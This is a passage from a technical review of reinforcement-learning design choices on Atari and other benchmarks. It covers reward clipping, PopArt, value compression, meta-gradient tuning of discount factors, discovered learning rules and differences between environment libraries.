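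A small experiment shows why PopArt adjusts the network's last layer as well as normalising the targets. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into their numerical values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, only a low learning rate was safe, so the network barely improved between the large examples. Normalising without adjusting the last layer allowed faster learning, but each large example spoiled the predictions for the small ones. PopArt allowed faster learning without spoiling those predictions.

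PopArt changes only the units of the value estimates, so the agent still trains on the game's true points, although it discounts them.

### Double DQN with and without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. They trained it with clipped rewards, with unclipped rewards, and with unclipped rewards plus PopArt, then compared the median gradient size in each game. Across the middle 95% of games, the medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards, almost four with clipping, and less than two with PopArt, from about 1 to 20. Clipping leaves a wide spread because games still differ in how often they give rewards.

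Without clipping or PopArt, the updates were far too small in some games or far too large in others at any learning rate, so the score comparison covers only the clipped agent and the PopArt agent. After 200 million frames of training, the PopArt agent scored at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in normalised score was +0.4% and the mean difference was +34%.

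That mean reflects a few large changes. PopArt raised the score from 5,409 to 49,066 in Centipede and from 14,841 to 56,218 in Gopher, but lowered it from 60,142 to 589 in Star Gunner and from 309,942 to 56,287 in Video Pinball. The mean also depends heavily on how scores are normalised. Human and random scores in Video Pinball differ by only about 1,400 points, so if each game's scores were normalised by the gap between human and random scores, the loss in Video Pinball would outweigh all the gains in the other games.

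The median is better evidence that clipping was unnecessary for good overall performance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the PopArt version also dropped DQN's clipping of the errors used in each update. The 2019 study of inductive biases compared PopArt against reward clipping in A2C agents.

### Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot

In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts, which are worth no more than pellets when rewards are clipped. It scored 4,964, compared with 2,711 with clipping and 6,952 for a human player.

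In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This strategy was safer and earned more points in the long run, 8,339 against the PopArt agent's 4,870. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that a short horizon partly explains the PopArt agent's lower score. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so they gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

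As a simplified example, suppose an agent has 1,000 decisions left. If it rushes for a big target, it earns 500 points immediately but reaches a harder level, where it hits a 10-point target on 10% of its decisions. If it stays where it is, it hits a 10-point target on 40% of its decisions.

| Objective | Rush | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| True points, no discount | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| True points, γ = 0.99 | 600 | 400 |
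| Clipped rewards, γ = 0.99 | 11 | 40 |
| True points, γ = 0.999 | 1,132 | 2,529 |

Staying earns far more points over the whole game, but with γ at 0.99 the immediate 500 points outweigh the later loss. Clipping makes the big target worth no more than any other, so the agent stays. Clipping and a low γ each distort the objective, but their effects can partly cancel out, so removing only one can lower the score. Without clipping, raising γ to 0.999 would also make staying the better choice. The 2016 experiment used the same γ throughout, so it did not test whether a longer horizon would have improved the PopArt agent's score in Time Pilot.

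### Compressing values instead of rewards

Another approach is to shrink large values with a fixed function. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used a function that grows roughly like a square root:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

The network learns h(value) instead of the value itself. To compute a target, the algorithm converts the next state's estimate back into points, adds the reward, and compresses the result again:

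target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′)))

This rule, known as the transformed Bellman operator, compresses the whole return, because compressing each reward separately would distort the objective. Ten rewards of 10 points would add up to about 24 after compression, while a single reward of 200 would become 15, so the agent would prefer 100 points to 200. Compressing the totals gives about 10 and 15 respectively, which keeps them in the right order.

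In a deterministic environment, the transformation preserves the best policy. Suppose every estimate already equals h of the correct value. Inverting h on the next state's estimate gives that state's correct value, adding the reward gives the correct value of the current action, and applying h to the result gives the original estimate. Since h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest compressed value also has the highest value in points.

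Pohlen and colleagues combined this operator with demonstrations by an expert human player and an extra training loss that let them use a γ of 0.999. Their best version outperformed an average human in 40 of 42 games. When they went back to ordinary updates on unclipped rewards in six games, learning remained stable but scores were significantly worse. Replacing the operator with PopArt also lowered scores overall. They suggest this was because the demonstrations supplied highly rewarding states from the start, before PopArt's averages could adapt, so the result may not apply to agents that learn only from their own play.

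Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, also changed the reward scale and the horizon. They combined normalised values with square-root compression and chose γ for each game, between 0.99 and 0.9998, according to how often rewards appeared. A modified loss kept training stable at these settings, where ordinary DQN became unstable or diverged. The longer horizon helped particularly in Skiing, Private Eye and Venture.

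DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, uses a logarithm instead. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, call the function symlog, for symmetric logarithm:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

| Return | Square-root function, ε = 0.01 | Symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 4.62 |
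| 10,000 | 199 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,999 | 13.8 |

Symlog compresses large returns much more strongly than the square-root function, whose εz term makes it almost proportional to the return at the top of the range.

### What changes when returns are random

Suppose an agent can choose between 40 points for certain and an even chance of 100 points or nothing. The gamble is worth 50 points on average, so an agent that maximises its expected score should take it.

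A network trained with squared error learns the average of its targets. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 40 points and an even chance of 100 points or nothing, which is worth 50 on average. With the square-root function, the gamble's targets are about 10.05 and 0, so the network learns about 5.02. This converts back to about 32 points, so the agent takes the certain 40. With symlog, the gamble converts back to about 9 points. Compression therefore makes the agent avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, where it prefers an even chance of losing 100 points or nothing to a certain loss of 40.

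Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that with random outcomes their operator may not converge to the compressed correct values. Their proof that it converges at all covers only discount factors below about 0.02, and they used 0.999. This matters in Atari because many experiments now use sticky actions, which add randomness by making the game repeat the previous action with a probability of 0.25.

One way to avoid this bias is to predict a probability for each of many possible returns instead of a single number. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) developed this approach. In DreamerV3, the possible returns are close together near zero and far apart at large values. If they include 54 and 147, for example, DreamerV3 represents a return of 100 by putting about half the weight on each, in proportions that average exactly 100. The network learns these weights as it would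 learn to classify images, so the size of an update depends on the error in the probabilities and not on the number of points. DreamerV3 then averages the possible returns in points, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the gamble its correct value of 50.

The method fails to give this result if it averages compressed values and then converts the average back to points. Disco103, a learning rule that researchers found by automated search, does this with 601 categories that represent values compressed by a square-root function, as Luo (2026) explains in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*. This order recovers the exact value of a single known target, but it would give about 30 points instead of 50 for the gamble.

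*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduced Wayfarer, an Atari agent that also uses a square-root function but converts values back before averaging. Wayfarer predicts quantiles of the compressed return, which are the values below which given shares of outcomes fall. For the gamble, half the quantiles would be 0 and half about 10.05. These convert back to 0 and 100 points, which average 50.

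| Method | 40 points for certain | Even chance of 100 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | 1 | 0.5 |
| PopArt | 40 | 50 |
| Square-root function, average then convert | 40 | about 32 |
| Symlog, average then convert | 40 | about 9 |
| DreamerV3's categories | 40 | 50 |
| Wayfarer's quantiles | 40 | 50 |

These are the values an ideal learner would reach, and real estimates will be less accurate.

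Even when value estimates are correct, reward scale still affects many agents because they also receive an entropy bonus. DreamerV3 balances this bonus against returns by dividing the returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. It never divides by less than 1, since magnifying tiny returns would magnify noise. Multiplying all rewards by ten can therefore still change how much the agent explores if its returns are small. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) normalised advantages for a similar purpose, so that one setting could work across many games. They describe problem-dependent settings as an "especially subtle form of inductive bias".

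### What game agents use now

Researchers later used PopArt in agents that learn many tasks at once, such as those in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018). But by 2021, square-root compression had become the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The leading agent of that period, *Agent57* (2020), used this compression.

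Some of the strongest agents of 2026 still use compression. Wayfarer has the best results on ten especially difficult Atari games of any agent trained on a single stream of experience, and it uses the same settings for all of them. Lintunen and Machado attribute its success mainly to skills it discovers for itself, so the result shows that an agent can reach this level without clipping, but it does not show how much the unclipped rewards contribute. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) describes an agent that practises in a learned model and uses plain symlog regression. The paper reports that this works well across reward scales. This form of compression undervalues gambles the most, but the agent's policy learns from returns measured in points, so the error enters only through the value estimates that stand in for later rewards.

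Reward clipping is still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agent on rewards clipped to −1, 0 and 1 and reports the true game scores, as the DQN paper did in 2013.

Reward clipping is simple and can be hard to beat. Sullivan and colleagues added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO and tested the modified algorithm on all 57 Atari games. The techniques made little difference when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, they recovered most of the lost performance, but the modified algorithm still did slightly worse than ordinary PPO with clipping. Symlog was by far the most useful addition. Predicting returns as a distribution over categories should in theory handle random returns better, but it made PPO worse, perhaps because a single set of categories had to cover every game.

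Newer methods also have limits on the reward scales they can handle. Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch, a game about catching a falling ball, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. At 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 on a scale where perfect play is 1, and adding PopArt raised this to 0.996. At 0.001, both versions scored close to zero. Disco103 scored at least 0.8 across the whole range, but when Luo repeatedly reset the memory that Disco103 carries between updates, it reached that level only for factors of 1 and above.

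## The 2019 study that replaced four built-in choices with learned ones

In 2019, Hessel and colleagues replaced four standard Atari design choices, including reward clipping, with adaptive components. AlphaZero's success without built-in Go knowledge partly inspired the work. The researchers wanted to know how much performance an agent would lose on the games those choices were designed for, and whether it would do better on unfamiliar tasks.

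| Hand-made choice | Learned replacement |
|---|---|
| Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 | PopArt, which rescales the learning targets to suit each game |
| A fixed discount factor | Meta-gradients, which adjust γ during training |
| Repeating every action four times | A second policy output that chooses the number of repeats |
| Shrinking, greying and stacking images | Raw colour images and a network with a memory |

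The study did not test DQN's practice of ending an episode when the player loses a life, because none of its agents used it.

### Adjusting the discount factor during training

A designer can tune γ by training many agents and keeping the best value. Meta-gradients adjust it within a single training run instead. The method comes from Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, and repeats three steps:

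1. The agent updates its network on a batch of experience, using the current γ.
2. The algorithm measures how good the updated policy is on the next batch, using a separate outer discount factor that stays fixed.
3. The algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher γ in the first step would have improved the result of the second, and moves γ accordingly.

The calculation in the third step is possible because the ordinary update is a smooth function of γ. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the chain rule gives

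effect of γ on the outer result = (effect of θ on the outer result) × (effect of γ on θ)

Suppose an agent has a single parameter θ, and raising it makes the agent more likely to wait. The agent waits once, earns nothing, and reaches a state with an estimated value of 10. The agent had valued the previous state at 8, so waiting was better than expected by 10γ − 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × (10γ − 8) to θ, and each unit of γ contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to that change.

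In the next batch, waiting is 2 points better than expected under the outer discount factor, so the outer result improves at a rate of 2 per unit of θ. The effect of γ is therefore 2 × 1 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.001 for γ, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.902. If waiting had been 2 points worse than expected, γ would have fallen to 0.898.

Changing γ also makes the agent's existing value estimates outdated. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the network the current γ as an extra input. Without that input, their agent's median score on 57 Atari games fell from 268% to 183%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. The same agent with a fixed γ scored 212%.

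They still set the outer discount factor by hand. The table gives median scores for games that begin from positions reached by human players.

| | Discount of 0.99 | Discount of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | 144% | 212% |
| Learned γ, with this outer discount | 233% | 268% |

Learning γ helped in both columns, but so did choosing a better outer value. When games began with random idle actions instead, the outer value made little difference, with scores of 281% and 276%.

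Hessel and colleagues set the outer discount factor to 1, as in Atari evaluation, to test whether the method could eliminate hand-tuning of the discount. The outer step is probably less vulnerable to the problems of undiscounted training because it sets only two numbers, the discount factor γ and λ, which controls how much the agent relies on observed rewards instead of bootstrapping.

### Choosing how long to hold an action

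To learn action repetition, the network produces two sets of probabilities at each decision, one for the action and one for the number of time steps to repeat it, and the agent samples from both. If the outcome is better than the value function predicted, A2C makes the chosen action and duration more likely in that situation. The agent can therefore learn to choose a new action only occasionally on a clear stretch of road, but at every time step near an obstacle.

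The agent receives only one image after each new choice, so it may miss events during a long repeat. It also samples the action and the duration separately, so if it goes left or right with equal probability, for example, it cannot always hold left for one frame and right for six.

### Learning from the raw screen

The fourth replacement gives the network the full colour screen (100,800 numbers) instead of DQN's stack of four small grey images (28,224 numbers). Convolutional layers compress the screen and pass the result to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. An LSTM can learn to track a moving ball or remember an object that flickers, so a designer doesn't have to decide how many frames to stack or merge.

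This design still has the built-in assumptions of convolutional layers. It is also limited in how far back it can learn to connect events, because training an LSTM takes computer memory in proportion to the length of the sequence. The study used sequences of 150 decisions.

### Three toy tests

Before turning to Atari, Hessel and colleagues tested three of the replacements on tiny problems, using an A2C agent with separate parameters for each state. They ran each agent 20 times and measured the average reward per step after 5,000 steps.

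The first problem is a chain of nine squares, with the agent starting in the middle. A move left costs 1 point, and a move right earns 2d/9 points, where d is the distance from the left-hand end. The episode finishes when the agent reaches either end, and reaching the right-hand end earns 9 extra points. Fixed discount factors (γ) between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. The meta-gradient agent started with γ at 0.95, which did poorly as a fixed setting, but learned to lower it and matched the best fixed values.

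Moving right is the best policy in this chain for any γ up to about 0.97, so the poor results at 0.95 and at low values reflect slower learning, not a wrong objective. When γ is closer to 1, the objective favors pacing back and forth over finishing. Suppose d is measured from the square the agent enters. One square from the right-hand end, the agent can finish for 10.8 points, or it can step left and right forever, losing 1 point and then gaining 1.56 each time. With γ at 0.99, pacing is worth about 27 points, although it earns only 0.28 points per move, compared with 3.7 for walking straight from the start to the right-hand end. An outer discount factor of 1 has the same flaw in principle, but the meta-gradient agent still learned well.

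The second test used the same chain with γ at 0.8 and multiplied every reward by a constant. Plain A2C deteriorated quickly when the constant was far from 1, while A2C with PopArt performed better across several orders of magnitude. Retuning the learning rate for each scale would also have worked in such a small problem, but the researchers note that this isn't enough in larger ones.

The third problem is a cycle of 11 states. One action moves the agent to the next state and the other leaves it where it is. The only reward is 100 points for choosing to stay in the eleventh state, ten moves from the start, and doing so ends the episode. An agent that repeats each action a fixed number of times may keep jumping over that state and have to go round the cycle several times.

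| Fixed number of repeats | Decisions needed to land on the eleventh state | Time steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Five repeats work well here but six work very badly, so a designer could not find a good setting by making small adjustments from a nearby one. The agent that chose its own number of repeats, up to 10, quickly learned a suitable number.

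### Changing one component at a time on Atari

In the main experiment, Hessel and colleagues trained an A2C agent with all four learned components on 57 Atari games, using eight random seeds per game. Each agent learned from 16 copies of its game at once. They then changed one component at a time, either restoring DQN's hand-made choice or using nothing in its place. At 200 million frames per run, testing one version of the agent on every game with all eight seeds took the equivalent of about 48 years of continuous play.

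Keeping the other components adaptive makes the comparisons easier to interpret. For example, an agent without action repeats can learn a higher discount factor γ to keep the same horizon, measured in frames.

| Component | Learned version compared with the hand-made choice | Result with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeats | Almost as good | Competitive for 100 million frames, then levelled off |
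| Discount factor | Slightly better | Very poor overall |
| Reward scale | Clearly worse | Very poor overall |
| Image processing | Better | The learned version already uses raw images |

Agents that chose a new action at every frame learned steadily in games such as Ice Hockey, James Bond and Robotank, but then stopped improving quite suddenly. The researchers suspect that these agents explored too little. The agents also needed more computation, so they were further behind when compared by training time instead of frames.

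Agents trained without discounting failed in most games, but in Bowling they outscored Rainbow and Ape-X, two strong agents based on DQN. Rewards in Bowling arrive long after the actions that produce them, so a short horizon is especially harmful there.

The learned discount factors varied widely between games. The effective horizon grew to around 1,000 steps or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, but shrank in Surround and Double Dunk. The agent with one tuned discount factor for all games scored only slightly lower, so much of this variation may have made little difference to the score.

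In the comparison of image processing, the agent given raw images had an LSTM, while the agent given images processed the standard way had a network without memory. The result shows that the hand-made processing was unnecessary, but some or all of the improvement may have come from the memory rather than the raw images.

### Why clipping stayed ahead of PopArt

Agents trained on raw rewards did very badly, even though their optimiser adapted its step sizes and the researchers capped the size of each update. PopArt improved scores greatly, but reward clipping still gave a significantly higher median score. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues had found that the two methods performed almost equally well.

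Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The earlier one used Double DQN with a fixed γ, and the later one used A2C with a learned γ. A2C's entropy bonus also makes its exploration sensitive to the size of rewards. In addition, the 2019 researchers chose the learning rate using an early version of the agent that had no adaptive components. They later checked that the rate was still reasonable, but it may have suited clipping better than PopArt.

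The two studies also summarised their results differently. The 2016 study took the median of the per-game differences, while the 2019 study compared each agent's median score across games. A large improvement in a game where an agent already scores above its median does not change that median. In Centipede, for instance, PopArt scored much higher than clipping, which left the agent stuck with a poor policy.

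Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping does more than control the size of updates. Collecting rewards as often as possible is a good strategy in many Atari games, and an agent that pursues it may explore differently or take fewer risks. Two results fit this explanation: the clipped agent scored higher in Time Pilot, and PPO performed slightly better with clipping than with DreamerV3's techniques.

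### From Atari to 28 control tasks

The learned components were competitive on Atari, but their main advantage should appear on tasks for which nobody had chosen the settings. Hessel and colleagues therefore trained the fully adaptive agent and an agent with all the usual Atari choices on the 28 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical control problems. They did no further tuning, but they removed the convolutional layers, because the observations were lists of numbers rather than images, and changed the policy's output to suit continuous actions.

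The adaptive agent achieved a much higher average score than the other agent. It did at least as well on each of the ten tasks where their scores differed most, and was rarely worse on the rest. Its average was also higher than that of A3C, a close relative of A2C that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, though the tuned A3C agent did better on a few of them.

The researchers replaced all the components together in this test, so it does not show which replacements helped. The tasks make some explanations more likely than others. There were no images to shrink or turn grey, and in all but one task a single observation was enough to recover the full state, so an LSTM had little information to retain. Repeating every action four times could easily hurt performance on a robot that needs fine control, and a discount factor tuned for Atari could give the agent the wrong horizon.

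Rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping each one separately does not change the objective. The paper does not specify whether the agent clipped rewards before or after summing them over repeated actions. If it clipped them afterwards, four steps worth 0.25 each and four steps worth 1 each would both count as 1, and improving beyond 0.25 per step would not increase the agent's clipped reward.

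PopArt may have helped even if clipping did no harm. An agent that earns close to 1 point at every decision has a return of nearly 100 when γ is 0.99, so the learning targets can become large despite the clipping. Rewards are less frequent in most Atari games, so returns are smaller.

The test is therefore good evidence that the Atari settings, as a set, transfer poorly to different tasks. It is weaker evidence against hand-chosen settings in general, since a designer would normally choose a new discount factor and number of action repeats for a robot. The study also used only A2C, and the learned components might combine differently with an algorithm that reuses old experience, such as DQN.

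### Later agents that tune more of their own settings

In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) used meta-gradients to learn as many as 21 settings instead of two, including the weights that balance the parts of the training loss. They started from IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that gathers experience on many machines at once. Their best version, STACX, also trained two extra policies and value functions, each with its own discount factor, to help the network learn useful features.

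STACX raised the median Atari score at 200 million frames from 243% to 364%. The score rose as the agent tuned more settings, both with and without the extra policies. On the Control Suite, a simpler version without those policies raised the mean score from 217 to 389 when agents learned from numerical observations.

These agents still need an outer objective, which has its own settings. STACX's designers had to choose an outer discount factor, outer loss weights, starting values for the learned settings, and a learning rate for adjusting them. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that STACX is "not a fully parameter-free algorithm", but argue that it needs no more tuning than IMPALA because default values work for the new settings. Changing the starting values made little difference in their tests, but they chose a new discount factor and learning rate when they moved from Atari to the control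 tasks.

The outer discount factor also largely determined the learned one. In the part of STACX that chose actions, γ converged to 0.995, the value the researchers had set for the outer objective. Only the extra policies and value functions converged to lower values. When the researchers lowered the outer discount factor in James Bond and Chopper Command, STACX's scores fell, but IMPALA's fell more when they lowered its fixed γ. Meta-gradients seem to have made the agent less sensitive to the choice of discount factor, though the researchers still had to choose one.

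### When the outer objective is itself short-sighted

Setting the outer discount factor to 1, as in the 2019 study, avoids choosing a number, but the outer objective can still be short-sighted. The algorithm measures the updated policy over a short stretch of experience and uses a value estimate for everything after that. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) point out in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* that existing methods take this estimate from the agent's ordinary value function, which the agent learned with the lower inner discount factor.

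Suppose an agent can either take 30 points and end the episode, or earn 1 point per step forever. With an outer discount factor of 0.99, the second option is worth 100 points and is the better choice. But if the inner γ is 0.95, the agent's value function estimates the points after the first step at only 20. The outer objective for the second option is then 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, which is less than 30, so it provides no signal to raise γ.

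Bonnet and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small chain task that requires a long horizon, starting with γ at 0.95. Standard meta-gradient agents failed to raise γ and settled on a short-sighted policy. Adding a second value function, trained with the outer discount factor, solved the problem. In the game Snake, with γ starting at 0.8, agents with and without the second value function eventually reached the maximum score, but those with it learned faster. They deliberately chose starting values that were too low, so the problem may be less severe in ordinary training.

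In the 2019 study, the outer step covered only 15 decisions. If it followed the usual method, the outer objective applied no discount over those decisions but used discounted estimates for the rest of the game. Bonnet and colleagues note that a leading meta-gradient agent developed later still scored below human level in Bowling, where Hessel and colleagues had achieved good results by dropping the discount.

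### Learning rules discovered by machine

Tuning γ leaves most of the learning rule hand-designed. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) introduced FRODO, a system in which a neural network computes the whole target towards which an agent updates its values and policy. In the game Catch, each update covered only three steps, too few to connect an early move with the final catch. FRODO still learned to play perfectly, which required it to discover a form of bootstrapping.

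On Atari, FRODO learned slowly at first but eventually overtook IMPALA's median score. The experiment lasted 16 billion frames per game, which is 80 times the standard amount and more than eight years of continuous play. FRODO also needed a hand-written outer objective and an extra consistency term that kept each target close to the next reward plus the discounted next target. Removing this term lowered scores considerably, as did making it ten times stronger, so the discovered rule still depended on the formula behind ordinary value learning.

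FRODO learns a new rule for each game, so every agent has to run its own search. An alternative is to search once, across many environments, and reuse the result. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) used this approach to discover an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. *disco rl* (2025), by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, scaled the idea up.

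The search begins with a randomly initialised network that defines the training loss. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns with this same loss. The algorithm then estimates how well the agents perform and uses meta-gradients to adjust the network. Besides choosing actions, the agents make predictions whose meaning the designers don't specify. By the end of the search, some of these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future choices would be.

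The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it without changes on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search had included. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or outperformed the best existing methods, and the search produced stronger rules when it used a larger and more varied set of environments. This is a broader test of transfer than the 2019 test, because a rule found on some games trained new agents on very different ones.

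People still choose the environments for the search and the performance measure that guides it. They also design some of the parts, such as the fixed square-root function in Disco103. There are many other ways to search for a learning rule, but *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between them before that study.

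## Experiments that change one setting of a game environment

The 2019 study changed one component at a time while the others adapted, whereas Castro (2025) held everything else fixed and varied settings that usually go unnoticed in a library's configuration. These were the frame skip, the number of stacked frames, the set of actions and the rule for losing a life. The agent was DQN, run in the research software Dopamine. Each learning curve averages five training runs with different random seeds and has a 95% confidence interval. The tests of frame skip and stacking used Atari-5, five games that other researchers had selected because scores on them predict results on the full collection.

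All four choices could change performance considerably. Castro calls the effects "big" or "large" without giving numbers, and wanted to show that such choices matter, not to recommend values. Other experiments give a better idea of the direction of the effects.

### Frame stacks and action sets

Castro takes the effects of skipping and stacking frames as evidence that an Atari agent does not observe the full state of the game. The argument is stronger for stacking, because older images would add nothing if the latest one contained everything relevant. Frame skipping also changes the agent's control, its exploration and, with a fixed discount per decision, its horizon, so it can matter even in a fully observed task, such as the pole balancing of Metelli and colleagues.

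An Atari joystick has nine positions and a fire button, which makes 18 possible actions. Many games use only some of them, so most libraries offer only a reduced set for each game. *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning* (2023) trained several variants of DQN with all 18 actions. They generally learned more slowly than with the reduced sets, but almost all reached similar final scores.

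The reduced set is not always better, though. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared action sets on six games. In the racing game Enduro, agents with all 18 actions outperformed those with the reduced set of nine, even though the extra actions had no new effects.

Redundant actions can matter because they change how an agent explores at random. In Phoenix, up-left, left and down-left all produce the same move. An agent that picks at random from all 18 actions moves left a third of the time, while one that picks from the reduced set of eight moves left a quarter of the time. The best achievable score is the same with either set, but the agents gather different experience as they learn.

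### Ending an episode when the player loses a life

Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, reproduced DQN and found that they needed its life-loss rule to match the published scores. In Breakout, the agent with the rule improved much faster. The agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores fluctuated far more. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the agent with the rule did better throughout.

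Roderick and colleagues considered it reasonable to tell the agent in this way that lives matter, since they found it hard to imagine a game in which losing one would be the best policy. But they saw two drawbacks. Many tasks outside Atari have no such signal, and training episodes no longer start from a fixed set of situations, because the game continues after a lost life. In Breakout, the next episode begins with whatever bricks remain, so the starting positions change as the agent improves.

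*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared the two rules over five runs each. The life-loss rule improved performance in some of the simpler games. The paper cites earlier work in which the rule hurt performance in other games because the agent could not learn the true consequences of losing a life. The choice of rule could make a dramatic difference for DQN's successors but mattered less for DQN itself, so even a careful measurement on one algorithm may not apply to another.

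Some researchers give the agent the same signal without restarting the game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024), which introduced a fast descendant of DQN, tested this variant and concluded that the resulting scores cannot be compared with those of agents that receive no information about lives.

### Different tasks under the same name

Software libraries still differ on whether to end a training episode when the agent loses a life. Gymnasium leaves this rule off, citing the advice of Machado and colleagues, while Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* turns it on, and CleanRL uses the same code as Stable-Baselines3. In August 2026, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* still described the rule as "the standard Atari convention".

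The defaults also differ in other ways. The table includes EnvPool, a library for running many copies of an environment at once.

| Default | Stable-Baselines3 | Dopamine | EnvPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a life ends a training episode | Yes | No | No |
| Sticky actions | Off | On | Off |
| Reward clipping | On | On | Off |

Any two of the libraries have the same default for only one of the three settings. With the first library's defaults, an agent learns to protect its lives in a game that responds predictably. With the second's, it learns to collect rewards over the whole game, which sometimes repeats the agent's last action. With the third's, it trains on the game's actual points.

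Even the sticky-action setting differs between sources. ALE's *Environment Specifications*, the documentation of the Arcade Learning Environment, gives a default probability of 0.25, the highest at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls. Stable-Baselines3 sets its own value to 0. Older Gymnasium documentation lists three versions of each game, v0, v4 and v5, which differ in sticky-action probability, frame skip and action set.

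Defaults can also combine by accident. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, the environment repeated each action for four frames and a wrapper repeated that four times, so each action lasted 16 frames. With γ at 0.99 per decision, this would stretch the effective horizon from 400 frames to 1,600, or about 27 seconds. The paper discloses the deviation and used the same skip in all its Atari runs, so its internal comparisons remain fair, but comparisons with scores from other papers are not.

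### What papers should report

Castro mainly recommends that papers state how the software corresponds to the formal problem: what counts as a state or an observation, which actions exist, how episodes start and end, and what the reward is. Castro also wants papers to publish their code, library versions and settings, and to report the evaluation discount separately from the training discount. The evaluation discount must be the same for all the algorithms compared.

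For the 2015 version of DQN, part of such a specification might look like this:

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount per decision | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reward | Clipped to the range from −1 to 1 | Game points |
| End of episode | Loss of a life | End of the game |

This takes a few lines in an appendix. The second and third rows matter as much as the first. In the corridor, reporting the discounts of 0.99 and 1 would not explain why the agent fetched the coin unless the paper also mentioned clipping. It would therefore make sense to apply Castro's separation of training and evaluation to every setting that differs between them, not just the discount.

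Castro also supports the old precaution of keeping tuning games separate from test games. This need not take more computing. *Beyond The Rainbow* reports 11.5 hours for a standard run of 200 million frames on a fast desktop computer. At that speed, trying one setting once would take about 58 hours on five games, compared with 27 days on all 57. The disadvantage is that an algorithm tuned on five games may score worse than a rival tuned on all 57. The test games are also not entirely new, because researchers have spent a decade choosing and reusing default settings on the same collection.

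The choice of test games can determine which algorithm performs better. When Castro compared DQN with its successor Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, the ranking sometimes changed dramatically. Castro therefore wants researchers to focus less on overall averages and more on individual games, and to justify how long they train their agents. But testing each game separately makes false positives more likely. If two algorithms were equally good and a researcher tested each of 57 games at the usual 5% level, about three would show a significant difference by chance.

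Reporting environment settings shows readers how experiments differ but doesn't make the results comparable. If one agent trained with a frame skip of 16 and another with a frame skip of 4, readers still don't know which would do better under equal conditions. Common defaults would do more to make results comparable, but there is a risk that everyone would tune their algorithms to the same arbitrary choices.

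### Action durations in Street Fighter II

In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) varied a single setting in the fighting game Street Fighter II. They trained PPO agents to play Ryu against a scripted opponent, also playing Ryu. The agents earned rewards for causing damage and winning, and were penalized for taking damage.

Some agents held every action for a fixed number of frames, some held it for a random number, and others learned to choose the number. Most of the agents that learned had separate outputs for the action and its duration, like those in the 2019 study, but one chose from a single list of action-duration combinations. The researchers tested each agent in 100 games against the training opponent, and most agents in 20 games against each of 11 new characters. The last column gives the average over those characters.

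| Duration of each action, in frames | Wins against training opponent | Average wins against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Fixed, 8 | 89% | 11% |
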